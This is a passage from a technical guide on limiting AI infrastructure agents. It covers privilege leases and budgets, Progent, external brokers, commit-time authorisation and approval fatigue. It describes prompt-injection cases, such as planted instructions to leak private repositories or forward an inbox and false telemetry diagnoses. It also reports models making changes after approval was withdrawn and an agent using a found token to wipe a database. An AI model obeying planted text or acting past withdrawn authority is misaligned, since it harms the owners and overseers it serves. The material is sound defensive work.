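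At the example company, a restore reads customer data and changes production, so under this rule the session that performs it must not also read logs that strangers can write to. The company would need a separate session for diagnosis.

Each right has a power. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the power, so an agent can hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. The price per minute is:

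Cost rate = stiffness × sum of (power × hardening) over all leased rights

Stiffness makes every right use more of the budget as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of those properties that the session already has. If the session has one of three properties, stiffness is 1.5, and if it has two, stiffness is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the budget.

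Hardening raises the cost of repeated requests. It starts at 1, and in the paper's example each earlier request adds 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. Refused requests count too, so new rights soon cost much more for an agent caught in a loop.

The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget would last for a set time at the new rate of use (10 minutes in the example). Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who can approve it and add a top-up reserved for that request. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every leased right.

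These rules limit how much extra privilege the agent can hold over any period:

Total of (power × minutes held) ≤ budget at the start + refill during the period + top-ups

The limit follows from the prices. Stiffness and hardening are never below 1, so each leased right takes at least its power from the budget every minute, and the budget can't go below zero. The agent therefore can't hold more than its budget covers, whether or not the prices affect its model's decisions.

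Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees depend on four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer, including tools and the credentials they hold.
- The baseline itself respects the ceiling.
- The owner has labelled sensitive data, untrusted input and outgoing channels correctly.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can withdraw them within a known time.

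They call the first assumption the most demanding. PocketOS would not have met it, because its agent took a token from a file and no issuer was tracking that token. The fourth is also hard to meet with existing products. If the budget runs out two minutes after the issuer hands over a 15-minute AWS token, the issuer needs a way to stop the token from working before it expires.

#### The worked example

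Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding assistant that can lease access to 50 repositories. Its budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

In one task, the assistant repairs a failing build, the automated process that turns code into a runnable program. It leases read access at 1.5 units a minute and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then adds write access, which raises the price to 14 units a minute, makes the repair in another six minutes, and releases both rights. The task costs 93 units. Leasing read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and kept write access open more than three times as long.

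In another task, the assistant summarises public issue reports, one of which contains a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The assistant starts leasing one private repository a minute. Its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth repository. The issuer combines the request for the ninth with the next 21 and shows the owner a single request for 22 private repositories during a job that needs none. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first lease, and the assistant loses all eight repositories.

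The ceiling stopped the assistant from publishing the eight repositories, because the session already combined untrusted input with private data. The budget did not prevent the leak, since reading a repository takes seconds and the assistant could have copied all eight long before it lost access. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to exposure, not harm. They recommend that rights whose misuse is irreversible go in the ceiling or require approval for each use.

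Parkinson and colleagues chose the example's parameters to illustrate the model's behaviour, and they state that their short simulation "should not be interpreted as an empirical result". The simulation used no language model. The proposal's main open question is whether agents would choose cheaper rights when they can see the prices.

The guarantee is older and better established. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed charging intelligence staff risk tokens for access to documents. In 2013, Salim and colleagues published a budget scheme for people's roles that already included the limit on total privilege. It relied on people saving their budget to avoid an audit. An agent doesn't fear an audit, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

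#### A budget for the example company

The example company can use the same arithmetic to size a budget. An orchestrator that reads logs and changes a zone has two of the three properties, so its write access uses 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute if hardening is ignored. A 20-minute lease uses 180 units, and twelve leases a day use 2,160. A budget that holds 180 units and refills at 1.5 units a minute would cover them.

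If the orchestrator were compromised and requested leases all day, it could use at most 180 + 2,160 = 2,340 units. That would give it 260 minutes of write access to a zone, or about 4.3 zone-hours, compared with the 96 it could hold with automatic renewals and no budget. If someone had mislabelled the properties and stiffness stayed at 1, the same units would give it 13 zone-hours.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's privilege by comparing each new set of permissions with the old one. It keeps a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. Unlike elastic least privilege, it has been tested in experiments, and it has no leases or prices.

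In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they do, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

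In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post a message. Granting this permission is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, Progent narrows the posting permission to that account without asking for approval. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows the instruction and proposes a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver identifies the rule as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

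Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions. They used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| All changes accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

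Most of the protection came from the first rules, which the model wrote from the user's task before it had read anything an attacker could have planted. The approval step added little in these tests because so few attacks were left for it to stop. On ASB, a second benchmark, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time with Progent and 70.3% without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

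Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have had few requests to review. The share could be higher for infrastructure work, because an orchestrator that has read access at the start of an incident needs an expansion whenever it finds something to repair, unless the initial rules allow the repair.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, which people can get wrong, and that planted text may lead an update to relax them. In the latest version of *Progent*, published two months later, planted text can't widen the rules without approval. But the owner can still set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, in which case the objection still applies.

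Two of Progent's assumptions don't suit an orchestrator well. Progent trusts the user's task, but an orchestrator's task often begins with an alert, which may contain text from outsiders. If an attacker can write part of the task, the first rules are much less useful. Progent also doesn't defend against attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry could stay within those permissions, because repairing a service may legitimately include changing its software version.

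The two designs could work together, since they limit different things. The example company could use rules like Progent's to restrict a lease to one operation on one service, and a budget to restrict how many leases the orchestrator holds in a day.

### How temporary privilege fails

The simplest way a lease can fail is by never ending. Microsoft's July advice warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* adds that permissions granted directly to an agent persist indefinitely and accumulate. One forgotten grant in one zone adds 24 zone-hours a day, six times as much as the orchestrator's twelve leases combined. The broker should reject any request without an end date, and the owner should regularly search for grants that the broker did not issue.

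Companies that have a tool for granting temporary privilege don't always use it well. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026) reports that its assessors frequently see weak settings in Microsoft's role activation tool, and that some companies don't use the tool at all. Some justify leaving out other important protections by saying that the tool already protects their administrators.

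Habitual renewal turns a lease back into standing privilege. A 20-minute lease renewed 71 times lasts a whole day. For access packages, Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that the responsible person receives a notice before access expires and can request an extension, which starts a new approval cycle. The new approval helps only if the approver asks whether the agent still needs the access.

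Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the pattern of renewals to adjust the baseline. If an agent leases the same right in most of its recent tasks, the system proposes that the owner add it to the baseline. The system also proposes removing baseline rights that the agent hasn't used. The owner still decides, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a right but not that it can safely hold that right permanently. For example, an orchestrator that restarts services every day should probably still get the right to restart only one service at a time.

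Budgets create a new weakness, because an attacker can drain them. Planted text could make the orchestrator use its whole budget on useless leases just before a real fault. With the example company's figures, the orchestrator would then wait at least an hour before it could get another lease in any zone. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as an attack on availability and not on safety, but a company whose orchestrator keeps services running has to protect availability too. A separate budget for each zone would keep an attack in staging from blocking repairs in production.

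A budget based on ordinary days may also be too small for a large outage. If all three production regions failed at once, write access to all of them would use 27 units a minute. The issuer would require 270 units before granting it, and the budget holds only 180, so the last region would have to wait for the owner. Each 10 minutes of waiting would add 1,500 service-minutes of downtime if all 150 of the region's services were down. The company could set aside credit for repairs that a separate monitoring system confirms are necessary.

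Elevation can be slow even when nobody has to approve it. Microsoft's directory activates a role within seconds, but an application that cached the old permissions may still refuse access. The delay is worse if the broker depends on the login service and that service has failed. The orchestrator then can't get new leases, and its last write access expires within 20 minutes. Either the broker has to keep working without the login service, or people need a prepared emergency route that doesn't use the broker.

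## Enforcing the limits outside the AI

A lease or a zone limits an orchestrator only if something outside the AI refuses requests that exceed it. Owners can also write their limits into the model's instructions, which takes almost no effort and often helps. But a model can still break a rule in its prompt if someone persuades it to, or if the facts behind the rule change and the model isn't told.

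### Why a rule in a prompt is not a boundary

Planted text causes the first kind of failure, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or by training a model to favour their own instructions. David C warns that blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword the same message endlessly.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested the second kind of failure in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. Five models carried out 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service. The prompt allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the model got no signal, in some it got a notice, and in some it got a tool for checking the current status.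 The table shows how often each model completed the task by making a change that was no longer allowed.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

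Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests.

The three strongest models almost always obeyed the rule when they received a notice. Without a notice, some failures were unavoidable because the model had no way to learn that the approval was gone. But the models could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

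Even if a model always checks that it has approval, it can lose that approval just after checking. The system where the change takes effect therefore has to do the final check.

### Proposing, admitting and executing a change

One way to do this is to use three separate components: an orchestrator that proposes a change, an admission service that decides whether policy allows it, and a broker that carries it out. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an admission service that approves a proposal by signing a certificate valid for one narrowly defined identity and a limited time. He and Yu's *Sovereign Execution Broker* describes the broker that checks the certificate and makes the change.

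A certificate can't limit an orchestrator that has its own credentials, because the orchestrator can send requests straight to the cloud platform. The platform must therefore reject changes from everyone except the broker and the people who hold emergency access. On AWS, an organisation policy can deny high-risk changes to every identity except the broker and sessions it has issued. The orchestrator must also be unable to use identities that these policies don't limit, such as the management account.

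On Kubernetes, the orchestrator's account can read and submit proposals, but it can't create, update or delete protected objects. The server also sends each change, before accepting it, to a webhook, a separate program that rejects any change to a protected object unless the change carries the identifier of a valid certificate.

### The firewall example

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes an agent trying to open port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, to the 65,536 internal addresses in the range 10.0.0.0/16. The agent submits a contract with fixed fields for the operation, target, parameters, constraints and risk level. The admission service checks the contract against the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate. The certificate records the contract, the network state the service observed, the period of validity, the policy version, a revocation number and a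 single-use code.

When the agent asks for the change, the broker makes eight checks:

1. **Signature.** The admission service signed the certificate and nobody has altered it since.
2. **Exact match.** The request has the same operation, target and parameters as the contract. A request to open port 22 would fail here.
3. **Time window.** The certificate is still within its period of validity.
4. **Policy version.** The company has not changed its policy since the admission service approved the contract.
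5. **Revocation.** The certificate's revocation number equals the company's current one. In an emergency, the company raises the number and so cancels every outstanding certificate.
6. **Changed state.** The network still looks as it did at admission. If an engineer has since removed that part of the network, the broker refuses.
7. **Single use.** Nobody has used this certificate's code before.
8. **Enforceability.** The platform, or a proxy that the broker controls, can enforce every detail of the contract.

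The last check is necessary because cloud permissions are often less specific than contracts. AWS can restrict a credential to adding inbound rules to one firewall, but may be unable to limit those rules to port 443. In that case, a proxy has to read the request and compare the port and addresses with the contract.

If all eight checks pass, the broker marks the code as used, obtains a credential for this one operation and sends the request through the proxy. It then signs a record of the result. If a check fails, it signs a record of the refusal, which can help owners detect an attack. David C advises owners to watch for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts show up as failures.

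The broker can confirm that a change matches its certificate but not that the change is a good idea. If the admission service approves a harmful proposal, the broker carries it out. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry led to repairs that looked routine, and a lax admission policy would approve such repairs. Besides requiring an independent alert before each restart, the example company could accept only software versions that its build system has signed.

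### What the tests measured

He and Yu built the broker as a prototype on AWS and timed 5,000 changes in each configuration. The table gives median times.

| | Kubernetes update | AWS firewall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change without the broker | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Time the broker adds | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| – reading the live state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| – obtaining a credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
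| Maximum requests per second | 820 | 240 |

These times exclude admission, which happens earlier. Checking the signature and matching the contract took about 0.3 ms, so nearly all the delay came from waiting for other systems. The prototype's database limited the Kubernetes rate, and AWS's cap on credential requests limited the AWS rate.

The paper's AWS figures are inconsistent. The time to obtain a credential, given as 105.2 ms in one sentence, and the total overhead, given as 195 ms in the conclusion, are both about 58 ms higher than in the tables. The higher figures may be left over from an earlier round of measurements. Even 195 ms is too short to matter for a restart that takes minutes.

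The broker can handle far more than the example company needs. The company's orchestrator makes about 12 changes a day, and the broker could process restarts for all 150 services in a production region in less than a second. But if an attacker compromised the orchestrator and the admission service approved its proposals, the orchestrator could change all 580 services within its reach in about 2.4 seconds. The owner should therefore cap the rate far below the broker's capacity, for example at ten changes an hour in each zone, and require a person's approval to exceed the cap.

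The researchers also sent the broker 1,000 test cases in each of nine scenarios, including forged certificates, altered requests, reused codes and out-of-date policies. The broker rejected every case. This shows that the checks work as written, but it provides little evidence that they would stop attacks the designers didn't think of, because the researchers tested their own prototype against failures they had built it to catch. They also simulated the network failures in a test harness. Finally, the tests assumed that the agent had no other credential, and PocketOS lost its database because its agent found another one.

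The check for changed state can also refuse good requests. At its strictest setting, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, because it treated even an edited description or label as a change in state. At that rate, the example company, which makes 12 changes a day, would have about one refused every two days. It could avoid most of these refusals by comparing only the facts that matter to the requested change.

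### How long an issued credential keeps working

In the tests, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at most, to stop acting on old certificates after the revocation number was raised, because it checks the current number every five seconds.

Those 5.2 seconds apply only to changes that the broker has not yet started, so full revocation can take longer. A credential that the broker has already obtained from AWS lasts at least 900 seconds. In the prototype, a proxy uses this credential and the orchestrator never receives it, which is a good reason to keep the proxy. An intruder who took over the proxy could still use the credential for up to 15 minutes, but only for the operations it allows.

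*Sovereign Execution Broker* gives a token lifetime of 60 seconds for Kubernetes, which is doubtful. *KEP-1205* (2019), the Kubernetes design document for these tokens, sets a minimum of 10 minutes for projected tokens, which Kubernetes places in a running program's files. The paper's prototype requests tokens directly from the server. According to both *KEP-1205* and the manual page for *kubectl create token*, a command that makes such requests, the server may grant a different lifetime from the one requested. The paper reports the lifetime requested, not the one granted. Until an owner has checked the expiry time in the token itself, they should plan for a lifetime of at least 10 minutes.

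The broker can end a Kubernetes token early by deleting an object the token is tied to. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the server rejects a token if that object no longer exists. The broker could create a small object for each change, tie the token to it and delete the object when the change is complete.

### Checking authority in the same step as the change

The broker reads the live state and then sends the change. If an owner withdraws an approval between those two steps, the change still goes through. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A faster broker shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

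Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a change permanent checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step. A database can do this with a transaction, which either checks and writes or does neither. For a deployment, the service would require five things:

- a live approval for exactly this deployment
- the facts that the approval relied on, such as the version now running, still being true
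- completion of every earlier step, such as testing
- a request that matches the approved deployment in every detail
- a task that nobody has cancelled or replaced.

One approval has to meet all the conditions by itself. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. If a system checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches version 8, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, even though the change is no longer authorised.

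The gap exists in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories describing flaws, all since fixed, that let an AI agent product act outside what someone had approved. In 12 of them, the product did something different from what the approval covered, such as running an approved command on another machine. In the other five, something changed after the approval, in one case a script that someone rewrote before the product ran it. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

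Rechecking an approval just before the change is not enough, because the approval can be withdrawn after the check. In one experiment, separate services held the approvals and the tickets, and the researcher withdrew an approval either before or after the last check. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
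|---|---|---|
| None | change made | change made |
| Check of the ticket's version only | change made | change made |
| Fresh look at both services before writing | refused | change made |
| Single-use reservation | refused | refused |

The reservation is necessary because no single transaction covers two separate services. The approval service issues a short-lived reservation for one exact change, and the ticket service uses it up as it writes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after that, but before the write, the reservation remains valid until it expires. However, the reservation can be very short. With the two services on separate cloud machines and sixteen workers changing different tickets, about 97% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and all of them within 300 milliseconds.

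An agent can keep working after a refusal if its instructions allow an alternative. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed software bugs and published the results, and the owner silently withdrew approval for production. All 12 fixes went to production without a check on the approval, and none did with one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published to staging instead, as its instructions allowed. An owner should therefore tell the orchestrator what it may do when the broker refuses.

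The protected service blocked every unauthorised change in these experiments, but this result was almost guaranteed because Santos-Grueiro scored the results by the same rule that the service enforced. The useful findings are that the weaker checks failed and that the stronger one added little delay. The shared checking program added 0.17 to 0.63 ms to the admission step compared with checks written directly into the service.

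Whether an owner can use this method depends on the service that receives the change. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a later design, sorts operations into three levels. At level A, the service checks a condition in the same step as the change. At level B, the broker checks just before it sends the change, which leaves a gap between the check and the change. At level C, the broker can only observe the result afterwards. The firewall example is at level B, because the broker reads the network and then calls AWS. At this level, an owner can shorten the gap and prefer changes that are easy to undo.

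### Separate changes that break a service together

Even perfect checks on each change can miss the combined effect of several. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three nodes (machines in a cluster) and needs two of them. Two agents each get approval to drain a different node, which means moving its work elsewhere and taking it out of service. Either drain alone is safe, but if both run at once, only one node is left and the service fails.

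Matching each request to its contract doesn't help here, because both agents do what they have permission to do. Limiting each certificate to one use doesn't help either, because each agent uses its own certificate once. The check for changed state would catch the second drain only if the first had already taken effect.

He and Yu say that their protocol does not solve this problem and that solving it requires shared reservations. The service has three nodes and can spare one. The first drain reserves that node, leaving two. A second drain would leave only one, so the system refuses it until the first node returns. The service that performs the drain also has to check this count in the same step as the drain, or two simultaneous requests could both be approved.

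*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the general principle that permission to make a change is valid only for the state in which the system evaluated it. The paper's MasuGate software coordinates the facts that decisions depend on, such as the number of spare nodes, rather than handling all changes one at a time, which would be safe but would make unrelated work wait.

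The example company would face this problem between zones. Suppose it needs two of its three production regions to serve customers at busy times. If each region has its own broker, two brokers could approve maintenance at the same time, so the company needs a shared count of regions that are out of service. The component that keeps the count needs no credentials for the regions, so an intruder who took it over could block maintenance or allow too much at once, but could not change any service directly.

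KedgeFlow does handle lost replies. Suppose the orchestrator asks for four more copies of a service and the reply never arrives. If the first request worked and the orchestrator asks again, the service could get eight more copies instead of four. KedgeFlow prevents this by treating the permission as used whatever the outcome, so the second request fails. Even if someone later finds that the first request had no effect, another attempt needs a new approval. In tests with 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 permissions, exactly 82 succeeded. Those tests ran on one computer, and a related test of lost replies used a mock target instead of a real cloud service. When the researchers deliberately made a policy too permissive, the system drained a node it should have left alone.

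### The broker as the new super-user

Critics can object that this design only moves the super-user's power to the broker. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, only the broker can take on powerful administrative roles. At the example company, a single broker that made all the orchestrator's changes could change 580 of the 600 services, and an intruder inside it would need no certificate.

A broker is much harder to compromise than an orchestrator because it makes no plans and reads only fixed fields, so it won't follow instructions planted in a log message. It is also small enough to review. The prototype has about 4,200 lines of code, and Santos-Grueiro's program for judging approvals has 227, backed by computer-checked proofs of the underlying model. The proofs don't cover the running services, and the broker also depends on its database, its signing keys and the cloud platform's identity system,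 so an owner has to trust much more than 4,200 lines of code.

The reply is weaker if language models help decide what to admit. He and Yu's design can use a group of validators to judge what a proposal means, though they warn that individual validators may be biased or compromised. Text that misled the orchestrator could also mislead the validators. The example company has only four kinds of job, so it can admit them by written rules.

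Using the earlier risk figures, moving enforcement to a broker outside the AI lowers the expected loss. If an orchestrator with a 2% yearly chance of compromise could destroy all 580 services itself, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 580 = 11.6 services a year. If a broker with a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise limited a compromised orchestrator to destroying 10 services, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 580 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.78 services a year. The broker's chance of compromise would have to rise to almost 2% to remove the advantage. These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion requires only that the broker be clearly less likely to be compromised than the orchestrator and that its limits work.

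The company can reduce the remaining risk by running one broker per zone, so that an intruder in a production region's broker reaches 150 services. A stolen credential would expose only one zone, although a flaw in the brokers' shared code would affect all of them. Each broker should run in an account that only administrators can change, because the orchestrator deploys software to the production regions and could replace a broker that ran there as an ordinary service.

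In the prototype, the admission service and the broker hold separate keys, but either key is enough to do harm. Someone who steals the admission service's signing key can certify any change, and the broker will carry it out. Someone who controls the broker can skip the certificate. To require both keys, the target has to check the admission service's signature itself. The prototype's Kubernetes webhook instead looks for a valid certificate in the broker's own records. An owner could make the webhook verify the signature directly and run it separately from the broker. If each key then had an independent 0.1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing both would be one in a million, although a shared weakness would raise it. Checking the signature directly is harder on AWS, where the platform receives only labels that the broker has attached to the session.

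The broker's database also needs protection from the restore job. If someone restores it from an old backup, the database no longer shows which certificates the broker has already used, and those certificates may work again. Administrators should raise the revocation number after any such restore.

### Whether the broker should fail closed

A broker that can't reach the revocation service must either refuse changes, which is called failing closed, or rely on the last number it received. He and Yu's prototype relies on the last number for up to five seconds, then refuses everything until the connection returns. If it kept relying on that number, an attacker could defeat revocation by cutting the broker's connection.

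Failing closed makes the broker a single point of failure for repairs. If the example company's broker works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and about 4 of the orchestrator's 4,380 yearly changes fall in that time. If each delay keeps one service down for an extra 30 minutes, the delays add about 130 service-minutes of downtime a year. A day-long loss of all 600 services would add 864,000 service-minutes.

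That estimate optimistically assumes that broker failures are independent of other failures. A network fault that takes down a region may also cut off its broker, just when the region needs repair. If that happened once a year and kept 150 services down for an extra hour, it would add 9,000 service-minutes of downtime, and failing closed would have to prevent one company-wide loss every 96 years to be worthwhile. Running several copies of the broker on separate networks makes such failures rarer, and the prototype runs three.

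The right choice also depends on the operation. Diagnosis can continue, because reads don't have to go through the broker. Kubernetes restarts crashed programs automatically, so many small faults don't need the broker either. Deployments and restores should fail closed, because most can wait and a mistake in either can be hard to undo.

Restarting a single service is a reasonable exception. The company could let a disconnected broker continue to approve restarts for 15 minutes, one at a time, under the last policy it received. The revocation delay for restarts would grow from about 5 seconds to 15 minutes. If each restart takes four minutes, an attacker who cut the connection could start at most four in that time. The exception should cover only operations that do no harm if repeated, since a disconnected broker may be unable to record which certificates it has used. Larger repairs would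 have to wait until the broker recovers or people with emergency access can make them.

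## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The broker refuses requests that break a written rule, but an orchestrator can follow every rule and still do harm. For example, it might restore a database that was working and wipe out a morning's orders. An owner can have a person judge such requests before they run. But people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully, so the owner has to decide which ones need a person's approval.

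### Sorting actions into four groups

The choice depends on whether the company can undo the action, how many services it affects and how much harm a delay would do. An owner can take each action through four questions:

1. Is it in the ceiling, or something that none of the orchestrator's jobs needs? If so, forbid it.
2. Can the company undo it completely, using copies and controls that the orchestrator can't change? If not, require one person's approval.
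3. Would a mistake affect only one service in one zone? If so, let the action run automatically.
4. If a mistake would affect more than that, can the action wait? If so, let it run automatically after a delay, with a way to undo it. If not, require one person's approval, because an engineer on call can answer within minutes.

The table applies these questions to twelve actions at the example company.

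| Action | Can the company undo it? | Services affected | Can it wait? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one failed service | Yes, apart from requests in progress | 1 | No | Automatic |
| Raise one service from four copies to eight | Yes | 1 | No | Automatic |
| Return one service to its previous version | Yes | 1 | No | Automatic |
| Deploy a new version of one service to staging | Yes | 1 | Yes | Automatic |
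| Deploy a tested version to all three production regions | Yes, if the old version is still available | 3 | Yes | Automatic, with delay and undo |
| Shut down five services that seem unused | Yes, if their disks remain | 5 | Yes | Automatic, with delay and undo |
| Restart every service in a production region | Not quickly | 150 | No | One person approves |
| Deploy a version that changes a database's format | No, the old version may be unable to read the new data | 1 or more | Yes | One person approves |
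| Restore a customer database from a backup | No, a leak of the data would be permanent | 1 or more | No | One person approves |
| Delete a production disk | No | 1 or more | Yes | Forbidden |
| Give any identity a new role | Not what the identity does with it | Up to 600 | Yes | Forbidden |
| Shorten how long the company keeps backups | Only until the first backups expire | 8 | Yes | Forbidden |

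The broker could delay a deployment by letting it run in one region for 30 minutes before starting it in the next. For services that seem unused, it could give the owners a day to object, then stop the services but keep their disks for a month.

The broker's hourly cap on changes in each zone should still apply to automatic actions. Without it, a compromised orchestrator could restart a whole region through 150 separate requests, each of which qualifies as automatic.

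### Making an action reversible instead of asking about it

A person who approves a command has to predict what it will do, which is often hard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them. Users' handling of approvals contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of it.

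YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to answer fewer questions.

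*Shall We Approve?* (2026) also places the decision before a command's effects become permanent, and relies on a snapshot the system can restore. It requires approval for every command, whereas YoloFS lets the user review all of a session's changes together at the end. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives its customers a similar chance to reverse a mistake.

Undo works only if the agent can't disable it. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete the history kept by git, the version-tracking tool, because git stores it in an ordinary folder. In YoloFS, only the user can accept the agent's changes or discard the whole session. Undo also can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files until the user allows it.

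The example company can make part of a restore reversible. The broker can load the backup into a new database instead of overwriting the live one, switch the services over, and keep the old database for a week. This takes extra storage, and switching back becomes harder as customers place orders in the new database. A person still has to approve the restore because it gives the orchestrator access to customer data.

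### How often people approve harmful requests

The best-known figure on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which asks users before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Careful and careless reviewers can both have high approval rates. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful ones. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work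 moving.

To find out how carefully people review requests, researchers have to include some that a careful person would refuse. Three studies from 2026 did this.

| Study | Participants | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 55.0% with a conventional prompt, 24.2% with the best display |
| Yan | 113 people from outside the software industry | 40.3% to 66.8%, depending on the permission system |

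In Anthropic's study, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, but the company was promoting that reviewer as a replacement for prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than engineers protecting a live system.

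In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests broke the user's instructions, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than an engineer who sees one bad request a month.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) simulated a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, some only mildly. When the system asked about every action, 88% of participants let the agent call an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

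Yan also found that people don't necessarily become more careful when they see fewer prompts. Participants who wrote their own rules in advance saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the out-of-task requests they saw, compared with 40.3% for those who saw every request. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests the first group saw. That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted.

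None of these studies tested engineers approving changes to infrastructure, so an owner can't assume the same rates. But they show that an owner shouldn't count on a person to stop most harmful requests. People may be better at noticing damage than predicting it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether they had. That figure is probably too high, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, but it is another reason to prefer undo where possible.

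### What the approver must see

If a compromised agent writes the description in an approval prompt, the description can be false. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes a prompt that reads "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the command downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it. The agent can also fill the prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part scrolls out of view.

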